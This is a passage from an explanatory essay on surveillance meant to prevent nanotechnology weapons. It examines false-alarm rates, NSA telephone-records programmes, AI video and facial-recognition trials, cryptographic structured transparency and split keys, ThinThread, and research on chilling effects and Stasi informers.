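Human reviewers could clear most of the innocent people. If they correctly dismissed 99 per cent of the 800,000 false alarms and recognised 99 per cent of the plotters flagged, about 8,000 innocent people and 7,840 plotters would remain under suspicion. But the reviewers' mistakes would raise the number of missed plotters from 80 to about 160.

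Real reviewers would probably do worse, because people are bad at spotting things they rarely see. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for particular objects. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. In the yearly example, roughly one in a hundred of the people flagged is a real plotter. If freedom officers missed 30 per cent of these plotters, about 2,460 would escape. Airports try to keep their baggage screeners alert by inserting pictures of fake weapons, and monitoring stations could do something similar with staged plots.

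Bostrom's panels of 100 citizens might be more reliable than single officers. If each viewer had a one-in-five chance of recognising a real plot, the panel would almost certainly cast the ten votes needed. If each had a 5 per cent chance of suspecting an innocent person, only about 3 per cent of innocent feeds would get ten votes. These figures assume that viewers make mistakes independently, but a misleading picture could fool many of them at once. With 800,000 alarms a day, the panels would also require everyone on Earth to serve about once every 100 days.

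The police researcher Thomas Cowper (2006) argues in *Molecular Manufacturing and 21st Century Policing* that centralised policing will not cope with nanofactories. He instead recommends a network of police, other agencies, private security firms and citizens. Local reviewers might be able to rule out a false alarm because they know, for example, that a strange smell came from a soap business next door. But dividing the work would not make the AI more accurate, and it could leave two organisations each holding half the evidence of a plot.

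### Acting on a one per cent suspicion

Investigators might not be able to resolve every case before a weapon was ready, and a frightened government might not wait for them. Bostrom discusses preemptive incarceration, or locking people up before they have attempted anything, as an extreme measure for a state without universal monitoring, though he does not recommend it. Such a state might detain anyone judged, on unreliable indicators, to have more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. He predicts that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter.

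His two figures amount to nearly the same standard, since one plotter among 101 prisoners is just under 1 per cent. The people flagged in the yearly example, at 0.98 per cent, would be very close to that threshold.

The threshold can look reasonable because a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, which many people would consider worse than one wrongful imprisonment. But a state could not calculate that chance without knowing roughly how many plotters there were. If there were 80 instead of 8,000, the same evidence would imply a chance of only 0.01 per cent. The state could learn the true figure by waiting to see what flagged people did, but not if it had already jailed them.

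Someone would also have to decide when to release the people imprisoned after the system flagged them. The world has more than 11 million prisoners, so 800,000 more would increase the total by about 7 per cent. If the system flagged another 800,000 people every year and none were released, the prison population would double in about 14 years. Innocent prisoners could not persuade a parole board of a change of heart, as a plotter might, because they never had a plan to give up.

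Bostrom mentions two milder policies. One is to stop people under weak suspicion from obtaining the necessary equipment and materials. For nanotechnology, this could mean refusing 800,000 people a nanofactory licence, which would harm them much less than prison and would work as long as the licensing system did. The other is to tag only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern". If the list included 90 per cent of the 8,000 plotters, the remaining 800 would not be tagged.

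### Searching records for unknown plotters

No government has run anything like the High-tech Panopticon, but the United States spent years searching a national database of telephone records for terrorists. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) explains how the National Security Agency (NSA) did it. Every day, certain telephone companies gave the agency nearly all their call records. The records listed the numbers involved and the date, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. The agency kept the records for five years.

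Analysts had to begin each search with a "seed", a phone number that one of 22 designated officials had reasonable grounds to associate with terrorism. They could then retrieve every number in contact with the seed, every number in contact with those, and every number one step further out. If each number had 100 contacts, the third step could bring in a million numbers.

The board, an independent government agency whose members saw classified evidence, concluded that the programme had "minimal value" in protecting the country from terrorism. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. It also knew of no plot that the programme had directly helped to discover. In seven years the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might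 have found anyway. The records were mainly useful for providing extra leads on known suspects, which largely duplicated the FBI's own work, and for showing that foreign plots had no American connection.

The board split three to two on key findings about the programme's value, according to the later *Statement of Board Members Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze*.

A narrower programme followed, in which the NSA no longer collected records in bulk. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later reported that the agency still received 434 million records in 2018, including duplicates, relating to more than 19 million telephone numbers. Setzer (2020) explained in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* that the NSA cited such records in 15 intelligence reports between 2015 and 2019, but only two gave the FBI information it didn't already have. One led agents to vet a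 person and take no further action, and the other led them to open an investigation. The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019 because of compliance problems.

These programmes are poor tests of a system that watches what people do with their hands. They followed contacts outwards from known suspects, so they could hardly have found someone who worked alone and called no one. Terrorist plots in the United States were also rare, so even a better system might have had little to find. The results are more useful as a warning about officials' confidence in surveillance. The government ran the bulk programme for years but could not point to one clear success when the board asked for evidence.

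The National Research Council's expert review, *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), deals more directly with unknown plotters. The Department of Homeland Security and the National Science Foundation requested the study, which took three years, according to Schaffhauser's *Report Casts Doubt on Anti-terrorism Tools* (2008). The committee concluded that automatically identifying terrorists by searching databases for unusual patterns was neither feasible nor desirable. Far more innocent activities than plots look unusual, so the false leads would exhaust investigators.

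The committee explained why banks' success in detecting credit card fraud with similar methods does not extend to finding terrorists. Banks have plentiful, well-organised data and many confirmed cases of fraud to train their software on. They can clear up a false alarm by contacting the customer, and they can tolerate missing some thefts. Investigators looking for terrorists have few confirmed cases, and their records are often incomplete or mix up different people.

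The committee found good scientific support for using behaviour and bodily signs to infer simple emotions, weak support for using them to detect deception, and none for using them to detect terrorist intent. It said that the authorities should never arrest or search people solely because of a data-mining result. Jailing people preemptively on a 1 per cent suspicion would break that rule if the indicators came from a computer.

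Since 2008, AI has become far better at understanding speech, text and video. A current model can follow instructions about what to look for without being trained on thousands of real plots, so the committee's judgement about feasibility is partly out of date. The committee did think software could usefully search for known patterns, and that this might force terrorists to adopt untried methods.

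The shortage of real cases would still make the system hard to test. The committee suggested hiding invented plots in real databases, or using the records of past terrorists, but noted that old cases cannot represent unprecedented attacks. To be 95 per cent confident that a system detected at least 99.991 per cent of plotters, testers would have to stage about 35,000 realistic plots, and the system would have to detect every one. Even a system that passed could miss real plotters who tried something the testers hadn't thought of.

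### What cameras can recognise

Recent camera systems are closer to the High-tech Panopticon because AI interprets their pictures immediately. For the 2024 Paris Olympics, France authorised a trial of software to detect eight kinds of event in video. According to a summary by the French Sénat, these were abandoned objects, weapons, people or vehicles going the wrong way, intrusions into closed areas, people who had fallen, crowd movements, overcrowding and fires.

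The software was generally good at detecting intrusions, direction of travel and crowd density. It was inconsistent at recognising guns and abandoned objects, and very poor at recognising fires and falls. Dumortier (2026), in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO*, reports that neither members of parliament nor the official evaluation committee thought the software had contributed significantly to the security of the Games. A report from the Assemblée nationale called the technology interesting but said the trial conditions made it too early to judge.

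Newer AI would probably make fewer mistakes, so the trial is weak evidence about what a system built in 2026 could do. But the French software had the easier task of looking for a short list of visible events, and a gun has a recognizable shape, while a nanotechnology weapon might look like a toy or a bottle of water.

Live facial recognition in London shows that false alarms can be very rare when the task is narrow. Police cameras compare passing faces with photographs on a watchlist. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the system led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the cameras scanned more than three million faces. The system produced ten false alerts, or about one for every 300,000 faces.

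That error rate is 30 times better than 1 in 10,000, but it applies to each scan. If cameras scanned everyone on Earth once a day at that rate, they would produce about 27,000 false alerts a day. Over a year, that would be one false alert for every 820 people, about 12 times as many as in the example with 800,000 innocent people.

The London figures also show that the share of alerts that are false depends on how many wanted people pass the cameras. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), from a group that campaigns against such surveillance, reports on a British Transport Police trial that scanned more than 330,000 faces. The trial's false-alert rate was about the same as the Metropolitan Police's, but it found nobody on the watchlist, so its only alert was a mistake. Plotters would be much rarer than ordinary wanted criminals,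 so most searches for them would also produce only false alerts.

More importantly, facial recognition finds people the authorities already want, and they couldn't put an unknown weapon-maker's photograph on the watchlist. The arrest figures also don't count the wanted people who passed the cameras unnoticed, and that number would matter most if one missed plotter could cause a catastrophe.

For nanotechnology, the closest equivalent to a face on a watchlist would be an unregistered nanofactory. The National Research Council's committee observed that judging people's capabilities, for example from suspicious purchases, is less subjective than judging their intentions. An AI that looked only for unregistered nanofactories could therefore have a much lower false-positive rate than one that tried to recognise plotters, though owners might disguise the machines as ovens.

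## Limiting what the watchers can learn

A monitoring system would do much less harm to privacy if it could raise an alarm about a weapon and reveal nothing else. Cryptographers can already build such systems for narrow questions. Their methods are still far too slow for continuous video of everyone, and people would still have to decide what should set off the alarm.

### The bomb-sniffing dog

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel explained the idea with an example at a 2018 conference. A police officer wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb. Opening the bag would also reveal the owner's medicines, letters and anything else inside. With a dog trained to smell explosives, the officer can leave the bag shut unless the dog barks. If the dog were never wrong, the officer would learn only whether there was a bomb. The owner would also hear the bark, so the officer could not easily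 lie about the reason for a search.

Garfinkel, who mentioned nanoweapons among the future technologies that might call for more surveillance, thinks software could examine data that no human sees and pass on only the alarms. Engineers could measure the software's error rate, which is hard to do for an individual officer's hunches. Software also wouldn't look up former lovers, which some NSA analysts did often enough that the agency had a slang word for it, "LoveInt".

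The sniffer dog example works well partly because explosives have a distinctive smell and few travellers have an innocent reason to carry them. A small weapon from a nanofactory might have no such signature. Each false alarm also exposes the contents of an innocent person's bag. At the error rate assumed earlier for the High-tech Panopticon, this would happen to 800,000 people a year.

Drexler proposed the name "structured transparency" for designs like this. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) defines it by rules about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with it. A weapons detection system that followed this approach would reveal only the information needed for a decision, and only with the consent of several independent parties.

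Ordinary ways of sharing information make it difficult to limit what the watchers learn. A driving licence that proves someone's age also shows their address. Anyone who receives a copy of a recording can keep it or pass it on. An inspector who checks the watchers for abuse must usually see the same private data, and could abuse it too. Trask and colleagues think cryptography can largely solve the licence and inspector problems, but can never fully prevent copying.

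### What the cryptographic tools do

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. In a simplified example, someone hides numbers by multiplying them by a secret 7. A stranger who receives 21 and 35 can add them and send back 56. The owner divides by 7 and gets 8, the sum of the original 3 and 5, and the stranger has learned neither number. Real schemes are far harder to crack and allow multiplication as well as addition, which is enough to run image-recognition software.

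*Encrypt What Matters* (2026) explains that in the usual arrangement, the person who supplies the data keeps the key and is the only one who can read the answer. This would not work for surveillance, because a weapon-maker would be unlikely to report a positive result. Somebody else would have to hold the key, and that key would normally decrypt the original recording as well as the answer.

Secure multiparty computation lets several organisations calculate a result from their combined records without showing those records to one another. Suppose three firms want to know their total sales. Each splits its own figure into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, keeps one, and sends one to each of the other firms. Each firm then adds the three numbers it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to total sales, but no firm acting alone can work out another's figure.

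Garfinkel describes a police use of the same approach. Someone robs three banks, and investigators want to know whether any phone was active near all of them. Traditionally they would collect tens of thousands of people's records from the phone masts near each bank. Researchers showed in 2014 how to find the phones in all three sets of records without revealing anything about the others. Another team designed a way to check one company's reported purchases against another's reported sales without opening either company's accounts. Mismatches can indicate tax fraud. Garfinkel believed the Estonian government had used this method.

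A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, you could prove to a colour-blind friend that two balls differ in colour without saying which is red. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. If you can see the difference, you will always know whether the friend swapped them, while someone who is bluffing has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row.

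A nanofactory could use such a proof to show that it had made only approved products, without revealing which ones. That would remove much of the intrusion from Phoenix and Treder's scheme, in which a central controller would know what everybody made at home. Proofs would not help with an unrestricted machine, because its owner would not send them to anyone.

Similar techniques might help with treaties. Governments often refuse inspections because inspectors could learn military or commercial secrets. Trask and colleagues cite research on checking nuclear warheads without revealing their design. If inspectors could check a nanotechnology laboratory without learning its secrets, states would have one less reason to keep them out.

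### Four keys out of five

Engineers can also split a key so that no single person can use it. In the simplest version, the key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each key-holder knows one other point on the line. Any two key-holders can draw the line and find the key, but one alone cannot, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. To require four people, engineers use a cubic curve, which takes four points to determine.

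Suppose five key-holders each have one point, and four must agree before anyone can open a recording. The key-holders might be a judge, a police inspector, a member of the opposition, a civil liberties group and a foreign observer.

| Attempted abuse | Would the split key stop it? |
|---|---|
| An officer tries to look up a former partner | Yes, unless four key-holders agree |
| A hacker steals three pieces of the key | Yes, because three pieces reveal nothing |
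| Police try to browse everybody's recordings | Yes, if every recording has its own key |
| Four key-holders conspire, or obey the same ruler | No |
| Somebody copies the video before the camera encrypts it | No |
| An investigator keeps a copy after a lawful opening | No |
| Officials set the alarm to flag protesters | Only if at least two key-holders notice and refuse |

If four of five key-holders had to approve each request, and each independently had a 10 per cent chance of approving an improper one, an improper request would succeed about once in 2,200 attempts. With a single key-holder it would succeed once in ten. But two absent or stubborn key-holders could block a proper request. If each were unreachable 10 per cent of the time, about 8 per cent of urgent requests would fail. Requiring only three approvals would cut those failures to under 1 per cent, but would let through nearly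 1 per cent of improper requests.

At about 2,200 false alarms a day, each key-holder would also need dozens of staff to review the requests. Since the recording would still be closed, the staff would have little to judge except the computer's reasons for the alarm, and they might soon approve almost everything. The Foresight Institute makes this complaint about the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which authorises intelligence wiretaps in secret and approved nearly all the requests it received.

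### How fast computers can search encrypted video

Before the key-holders could consider an alarm, a computer would have to find something suspicious in the encrypted recordings. *PRICE* (2026), a paper on recognising encrypted images, reports speeds from earlier research. One program took 2,271 seconds, or about 38 minutes, to classify one picture on one processor thread. With 50 threads and 50 pictures, the average fell to 79 seconds per picture. The pictures came from a standard test set and were only 32 pixels square. A frame of high-definition video has about 2,000 times as many pixels.

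Newer software classifies larger pictures in a few seconds. Researchers have also begun finding objects within a scene, which a camera network would need to do. *Orion* (2023) describes doing this on one encrypted picture 448 pixels square, then the largest computation of its kind. *Peregrine* (2025) reports encrypted object detection with simpler formulas inside the neural network, and *Secure and Efficient UAV-Based Face Detection via Homomorphic Encryption and Edge Computing* (2025) proposes detecting faces in encrypted drone pictures.

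If a machine took three seconds per picture, checking one frame a minute from each of 8 billion people would keep 400 million machines running constantly. Assuming each machine rents for $1 an hour, that comes to 5 cents per person per hour, about three times Bostrom's figure of $140 a year per person for the entire system. Checking one frame a second would take 24 billion machines. Judging whether an hour of somebody's hand movements amounts to building a weapon is also much harder than recognising an object in a still picture.

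Speed may not always be an obstacle. The average of 79 seconds was 134 times faster than the previous version of the same method. If the three-second time fell by another factor of a thousand, processing one frame a second would take 24 million machines, which would fit within Bostrom's budget. In late 2026, though, *PRICE* still describes fully encrypted image recognition as too slow for services that need a quick answer.

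Engineers can save time by encrypting less. *Encrypt What Matters* examines methods that protect only the sensitive part of a picture, but nearly everything in a recording of someone's home is sensitive. *PRICE* favours dividing the work between different machines. The least demanding option would be for each person's camera to analyse its own video and send only alarms. But the owner might tamper with the camera, and whoever supplied its software updates could change what it looked for.

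Comparing lists requires far less computing than interpreting video. A government could check purchases of a controlled "vitamin" against a register of licensed nanofactories without collecting either list in readable form. Structured transparency is therefore much closer to practical use for tracking equipment than for watching people.

### Shields that guard against one another

In the Foresight Institute's chapter on physical threats, Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson propose a far more ambitious system called "multipolar active shields". Like Drexler's original active shields, these would detect and stop attacks automatically, but no single organisation would control them. The chapter belongs to a book that Duettmann (2024) later updated as *Gaming the Future*.

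Sensors would collect encrypted data about the use of dangerous technologies. Software would reveal the data only when it met criteria, called tripwires, that the parties had agreed in advance. Robots would then stop the attack. Several separately controlled parts of the system would watch one another as well as the public, and if one part began to use force improperly, the others together would be strong enough to shut it down. This arrangement is meant to keep safety from depending on any one part being incorruptible.

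In a system of five equally strong parts, the honest ones could defeat one or two rogues, but three rogues could defeat the other two. The parts might also fail together if they all ran the same faulty software.

The authors acknowledge other weaknesses. Nuclear tests are large and have no innocent private purpose, so monitoring them barely affects ordinary life. Detecting the misuse of nanotechnology could require sensors that check molecular processes in small laboratories. The authors doubt that homes could remain exempt from monitoring, because someone could make a substantial arsenal in a small building. Encryption would limit what people learned from the sensors but would not remove them.

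The parts of the system could also police violence much more easily than leaks. Other parts could detect a robot attacking someone, but they might never detect an operator passing on a secret. A privacy-preserving system has to hide what it observes, which makes it hard to prove that nobody is misusing the data. One hope is that zero-knowledge proofs will help. Such a proof could show that the official software followed the agreed rules, but not that nobody had a second copy of the data.

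Sensors could also report things that never happened. Cryptography can show that a message came from a particular sensor, but not that the sensor was working or that nobody had placed false evidence in front of it. Programmers who write smart contracts call this the Oracle Problem, and the paper does not claim to solve it.

They worry most about how such a shield would first be deployed. A state that could deploy one could also deploy a version without the safeguards and use it to disarm its rivals. A rival that feared this might attack first. They would like all the powers to deploy together, but admit they have "no simple answer". They also fear that an active shield might become a permanent military takeover.

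### ThinThread

The Foresight paper cites ThinThread, a prototype that NSA engineers built around 2000, as a precedent for encrypted monitoring. According to the paper, ThinThread would have kept data about individuals encrypted until a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime, though the engineers' own accounts are less clear-cut.

Edward Loomis helped to lead a research centre at the US National Security Agency. In Frontline's *Edward Loomis*, a 2013 interview, he says his team spent less than $3 million on software that could sort internet traffic, pick out messages of intelligence value and recognise when an American was involved. His colleague William Binney suggested encrypting the Americans' identities and giving the key to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The agency's general counsel refused, arguing that even this would create an illegal record of people's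 contacts. Binney had a programmer add the encryption one weekend anyway. Loomis says it worked in a small local test, but nobody ever gave the court the key.

A draft report by the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009) supports part of this story. According to the report, the agency proposed in 1999 that analysts trace chains of calls through American telephone numbers that they could not see. The Justice Department replied that this was still electronic surveillance, and that the agency could not do it to Americans without the court's approval. emptywheel's *In Newly Released IG Reports, Administration Redacted Discussion of the Bill Binney* (2015), which attributes the idea to Binney, quotes a later footnote saying the department had since changed its view. Any encrypted system for watching the public would raise the same legal question of whether a search takes place if only a machine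 processes the data.

The agency cancelled ThinThread in August 2001, a few weeks before the 11 September attacks, in favour of a much larger project called Trailblazer. The Intercept's *Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers* (2017) reports that the director, Michael Hayden, justified the decision by saying that his lawyers doubted ThinThread would work on a global scale and thought it would collect too much American data. Kirk Wiebe, another member of the team, replies in Frontline's *J. Kirk Wiebe* that five technical panels had recommended using it, and Binney told PBS that the team had offered to install it at 18 sites for $9.5 million. They were hardly neutral, since they later started a company to develop the idea. Loomis concedes that the prototype lacked proper documentation and maintenance support.

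After the attacks, President Bush authorised the agency to collect Americans' communications without warrants. In the Baltimore Sun article *NSA rejected system that sifted phone data legally*, Gorman (2006) reported that officials reused ThinThread's analysis software but left out the encryption and the automatic log of analysts' searches. One of her sources said including the encryption would have taken minutes. Diane Roark, who oversaw the agency for the House Intelligence Committee, says in Frontline's *Diane Roark* that she repeatedly asked Hayden why he had removed the protections. By her account, he finally answered, "We have the power; we don't need them."

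Some details remain uncertain. Gorman's sources were anonymous, and Loomis says the Baltimore Sun's article contained inaccuracies. But Roark and The Intercept agree with Gorman that the agency used part of the system without its privacy protections. Loomis believes some of the team's concepts survived under other names, but he says the code disappeared. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004) might settle more of the dispute, but officials have blacked out most of it. A readable passage shows that the agency's managers rejected two of the six recommendations and accepted the others only in part.

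The people ThinThread's encryption was meant to restrain left it out when the country was frightened and they believed the president's wartime powers were enough. Giving the keys to outsiders would make this harder, because officials would need their cooperation to read the existing recordings. But a government could still install a second set of cameras without encryption.

### Who sets the tripwires

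If the software is correct and nobody has tampered with the cameras, cryptography can keep a recording unreadable until enough key-holders agree. It can also show that a computer followed a particular rule. Garfinkel cites work by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll on proving that officials are still using an approved procedure, even when its details are secret. That could partly answer police who say that openness would help plotters. But someone would first have to read the secret procedure and approve it, and the proof would not show whether the procedure was a good one.

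Trask and colleagues similarly call their own tools "morally agnostic". A company could analyse people's online activity in perfectly encrypted form and still use the results to manipulate them. A state could keep all conversations private except those that criticised the government. The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway (2015) makes the broader point that cryptography "rearranges power".

Someone who chooses the questions can learn a great deal from a system that answers only yes or no, since 33 well-chosen questions are enough to single out one person among 8 billion. In AI Prospects' *Security without Dystopia*, Drexler therefore suggests limiting the number and kind of questions investigators can ask, and closing old records to them. With a limit of 2,200 openings a day, enough to follow up the false alarms in the earlier example, officials would need about 10,000 years to look at everybody.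 But they could work through a list of 50,000 journalists, judges and opposition politicians in just over three weeks.

Drexler's own sketch of a system for detecting domestic threats relies less on encrypted computation. AI would examine rich data sources inside a secure boundary and report only specific threats. This could be much faster, but privacy would depend on the boundary staying secure and on the AI reporting nothing else. Drexler acknowledges that large systems like this would be complex, could fail in many ways and would have to earn people's trust.

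The choice of tripwire also affects how much the public can check. A rule to report any unregistered nanofactory could be public, because plotters would already have guessed it. Citizens could debate it, and outside experts could test whether the software followed it. A rule based on suspicious behaviour would probably have to be secret, since plotters who knew it could avoid triggering it. The public would then have to trust whoever wrote it, however good the encryption was.

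## What constant monitoring does to civil liberties

Pervasive surveillance would put a camera and a microphone in every bedroom, even if the operators were honest and the encryption was perfect. People would lose privacy whether or not anyone opened the recordings, and they would probably become more careful about what they said and read. Some would have to explain themselves to the police over things they had not done.

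### Harms that need no corrupt official

Bostrom lists several of these harms only briefly, because he thinks they are already well known. Constant surveillance could let a dominant ideology or an intolerant majority impose itself on every part of life. People with unusual lifestyles or unpopular beliefs could no longer rely on anonymity. Anyone who believed everything was on the record might become "blandly conventional", for fear of an outrage mob or permanent damage to their career.

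Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon includes some protections. Software would blur intimate body parts, and it could hide faces and name tags until investigators needed them. AI and human supervisors would watch the officers for abuse. But blurring the images would not keep conversations private. If a man told his brother that he had cancer, the recording would still reveal the diagnosis.

The tag would also record both sides of every confidential conversation. Lawyers could not promise clients that nobody else would ever hear what they said, and journalists and doctors would have the same problem. At home, people also try out ideas they are not ready to defend, such as a religious doubt or a half-formed political opinion, and they might stop if a machine were classifying what they said.

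Courts mostly punish completed acts, or attempts that have gone well beyond thinking about a crime and buying supplies. Preventive policing would have to intervene earlier, because a nanofactory could finish a weapon so quickly. Some legislatures have already moved in this direction. In Britain it is a crime to collect or view, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist, and since 2019 the maximum sentence has been 15 years. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the reader planned an attack.

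Questioning by a freedom officer would be far milder than preemptive incarceration, but people would still have to answer to the police for lawful behaviour in their own homes. If the police stopped someone early, nobody could find out whether that person would have gone on to do harm.

The mistakes would fall more heavily on some people than on others. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms. Many of them produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, although the best algorithms had much smaller gaps. If a monitoring system had an average false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, but the rate was ten times higher for one tenth of the population than for everyone else, that tenth would receive 53 per cent of the false alarms. Over 50 years the system would wrongly flag about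 1 in 38 of them at least once, compared with 1 in 380 of the others.

The same recording can also harm some people more than others. Context's *Q&A*, an interview with a privacy expert, reports that the Trump administration planned to screen the social media of immigrants and visa applicants for what it called antisemitic activity and to reject applications on that basis. A citizen could post the same words without risking removal from the country.

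### Reading about dirty bombs after June 2013

Lawyers call it a "chilling effect" when people avoid lawful behaviour because they fear the consequences. Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA, which newspapers began publishing in June 2013, gave researchers a chance to measure one, because far more people learned about the surveillance that month while the surveillance itself did not suddenly change.

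*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined traffic to 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs, suicide attacks and nuclear enrichment. Penney selected the articles using a list of terrorism-related keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. They received 81 million views from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views were about 19 per cent lower after the June 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance than before.

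A simple average can hide an existing trend, so Penney also fitted one line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after. The lines showed an immediate drop in views of about a third. He then removed the article on Hamas from the data, because two wars in Gaza had raised its readership from a typical 72,000 views a month to around a million. Without it, the immediate drop was 24 per cent, and the trend reversed from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000.

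Wikipedia as a whole lost about 15 per cent of its views at the same time, which could explain more than half of the drop for the terrorism articles. But Wikipedia's overall traffic then grew again, while views of the terrorism articles kept falling. Views of 25 articles on less worrying subjects, mostly security agencies, did not change significantly.

The evidence for a sudden fall is therefore fairly good, but the evidence for a lasting one is weaker, because the reversal appears only when Penney leaves out Hamas. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, which would exaggerate the fall. Page views also do not identify the people who stayed away, who might have been students, nervous citizens or a few people with bad intentions.

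Chemistry students, journalists and voters would all have good reasons to read about nanotechnology weapons, but a system aimed at weapon-makers would be most likely to detect exactly that reading. In 2013, readers worried about being monitored could switch search engines. One study found that use of DuckDuckGo, which promises not to track people, rose after that year's surveillance disclosures. Switching would not help somebody wearing a tag that films the screen.

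### Newer experiments

*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, published by Festic, Büchi and colleagues in 2026, describes an experiment that randomised reminders of surveillance, which the Wikipedia study could not do. Over six weeks, 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland received 19 prompts, each with a notification and a news article. A random 70 per cent of the prompts drew attention to the tracking of people's data. For example, one control article described an abortion ban in some US states, while the surveillance version described women deleting period-tracking apps because they feared that prosecutors could use the data.

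After reading about tracking, people were slightly less comfortable sharing an opinion online, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds that they felt comfortable searching for related information fell by 13 per cent, and the odds that they would disclose something personal fell by 23 per cent. But people who happened to receive more of these articles over the six weeks were not consistently more inhibited than those who received fewer. The articles also differed in more than whether they mentioned tracking, since a story about possible prosecution is frightening in itself.

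These effects are small, but the treatment was also weak. Participants already tended to agree with statements such as "My every move is watched online", scoring 3.69 out of 5 without any reminder and 3.77 with one. The experiment therefore measured how a little extra awareness affects people who already feel watched, and it cannot show how they would behave if they had never felt watched or if they wore a camera all day.

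*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, where the government has jailed critics and intercepted internet traffic. Participants who first read that the government might be able to see what they did online were 3.3 percentage points more likely than the control group to choose "prefer not to answer" on politically sensitive questions. The effect was clearest on a question about whether protest is justified, which 29 per cent of the control group declined to answer even without the reminder. The reminder made no difference to a harmless question about working more than 50 hours a week.

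Another group read that encryption would keep their answers confidential, and the message had no measurable effect. That is discouraging for structured transparency, which is based on the assumption that people will feel freer if cryptography limits what the watchers learn. But a brief assurance in an online survey is a weak test, particularly in a country whose government once told people to install software that could decrypt their browsing.

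Other studies have found little or no chilling effect. According to a review of earlier work by Festic and colleagues, teaching 500 Austrian students about data collection did not make them more inhibited. A German law against online hate speech had little visible effect on more than seven million Facebook comments. People can also adapt to surveillance when they can still keep some things private. After Hong Kong's national security law, people who opposed the government were more afraid, but they managed their privacy more carefully and became more politically active.

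*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which each person weighs the wish to dissent against the risk of punishment. In the model, a person may do best by dissenting a little when surveillance is imperfect. Under perfect surveillance, bold people dissent as much as they want to, and everyone else conforms completely. Real people are less calculating, but the model gives a reason to doubt that the modest effects found in surveillance experiments would grow in proportion to the number of cameras.

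### Pressure to conform

Chilling effects may be mostly a form of social conformity rather than a result of fear of punishment, according to a later theory of Penney's that Chen (2026) describes in *Book review*. Passengers at a crowded bus stop, for example, queue although no law requires it, because others would scold anyone who pushed in. Penney names four conditions that strengthen the effect: observation, uncertainty about the rules, a personal threat, and an authority behind it. The High-tech Panopticon could combine all four, because the tag monitors its wearer, the alarm criteria may have to be secret, and an officer can speak to the wearer directly.

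People with minority views would probably feel the pressure of constant monitoring most. The Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical* cites an experiment by the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff, who found that awareness of surveillance made people less willing to voice minority political opinions online.

Under pervasive surveillance, researchers whose work resembled a weapon-maker's might avoid subjects that looked suspicious, including the research on defences that Freitas thinks the world will need. Economists did something similar after a "stop list" of terms that the US government had flagged became public in early 2025. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, found that economists at universities more dependent on federal money then wrote less about gender, race and the environment in those terms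 than other American and British economists. Self-censorship explained this better than cancelled grants did. The economists feared for their funding, however, so this is evidence about political pressure more than about cameras.

### Informers in East Germany

Bostrom expects that if effective monitoring prevented most crime, people might trust one another more and new kinds of cooperation could develop, though the best evidence on long-term surveillance suggests the opposite.

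In the 1980s the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, who reported on their friends, colleagues and neighbours. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, compared counties with different numbers of informers. The most active type of informer made up 0.38 per cent of the population in an average county, or about one person in 260, with a range of 0.12 to 1.03 per cent across counties.

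The Stasi might have sent more informers to places that were already distrustful or poor, so simply comparing places with more and fewer informers could mislead. Each Stasi district office chose its own methods, although Berlin controlled almost everything else that districts did, so the economists compared counties on opposite sides of district borders. They used the density of informers in the rest of each district to isolate the part of the difference that came from the district's policy. They then followed people, classifying them by where they had lived just before the Berlin Wall fell, even if they later moved.

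An increase of 0.14 percentage points in the density of Stasi informers, roughly one extra for every 700 people, reduced trust in strangers by a tenth of a standard deviation. This effect is small, but it appeared in surveys from 2003 and 2008, more than a decade after the Stasi was dissolved. The same increase lowered monthly income by €84 and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. The journal version, by Lichter and colleagues (2021), also reports persistently lower trust in people and institutions.

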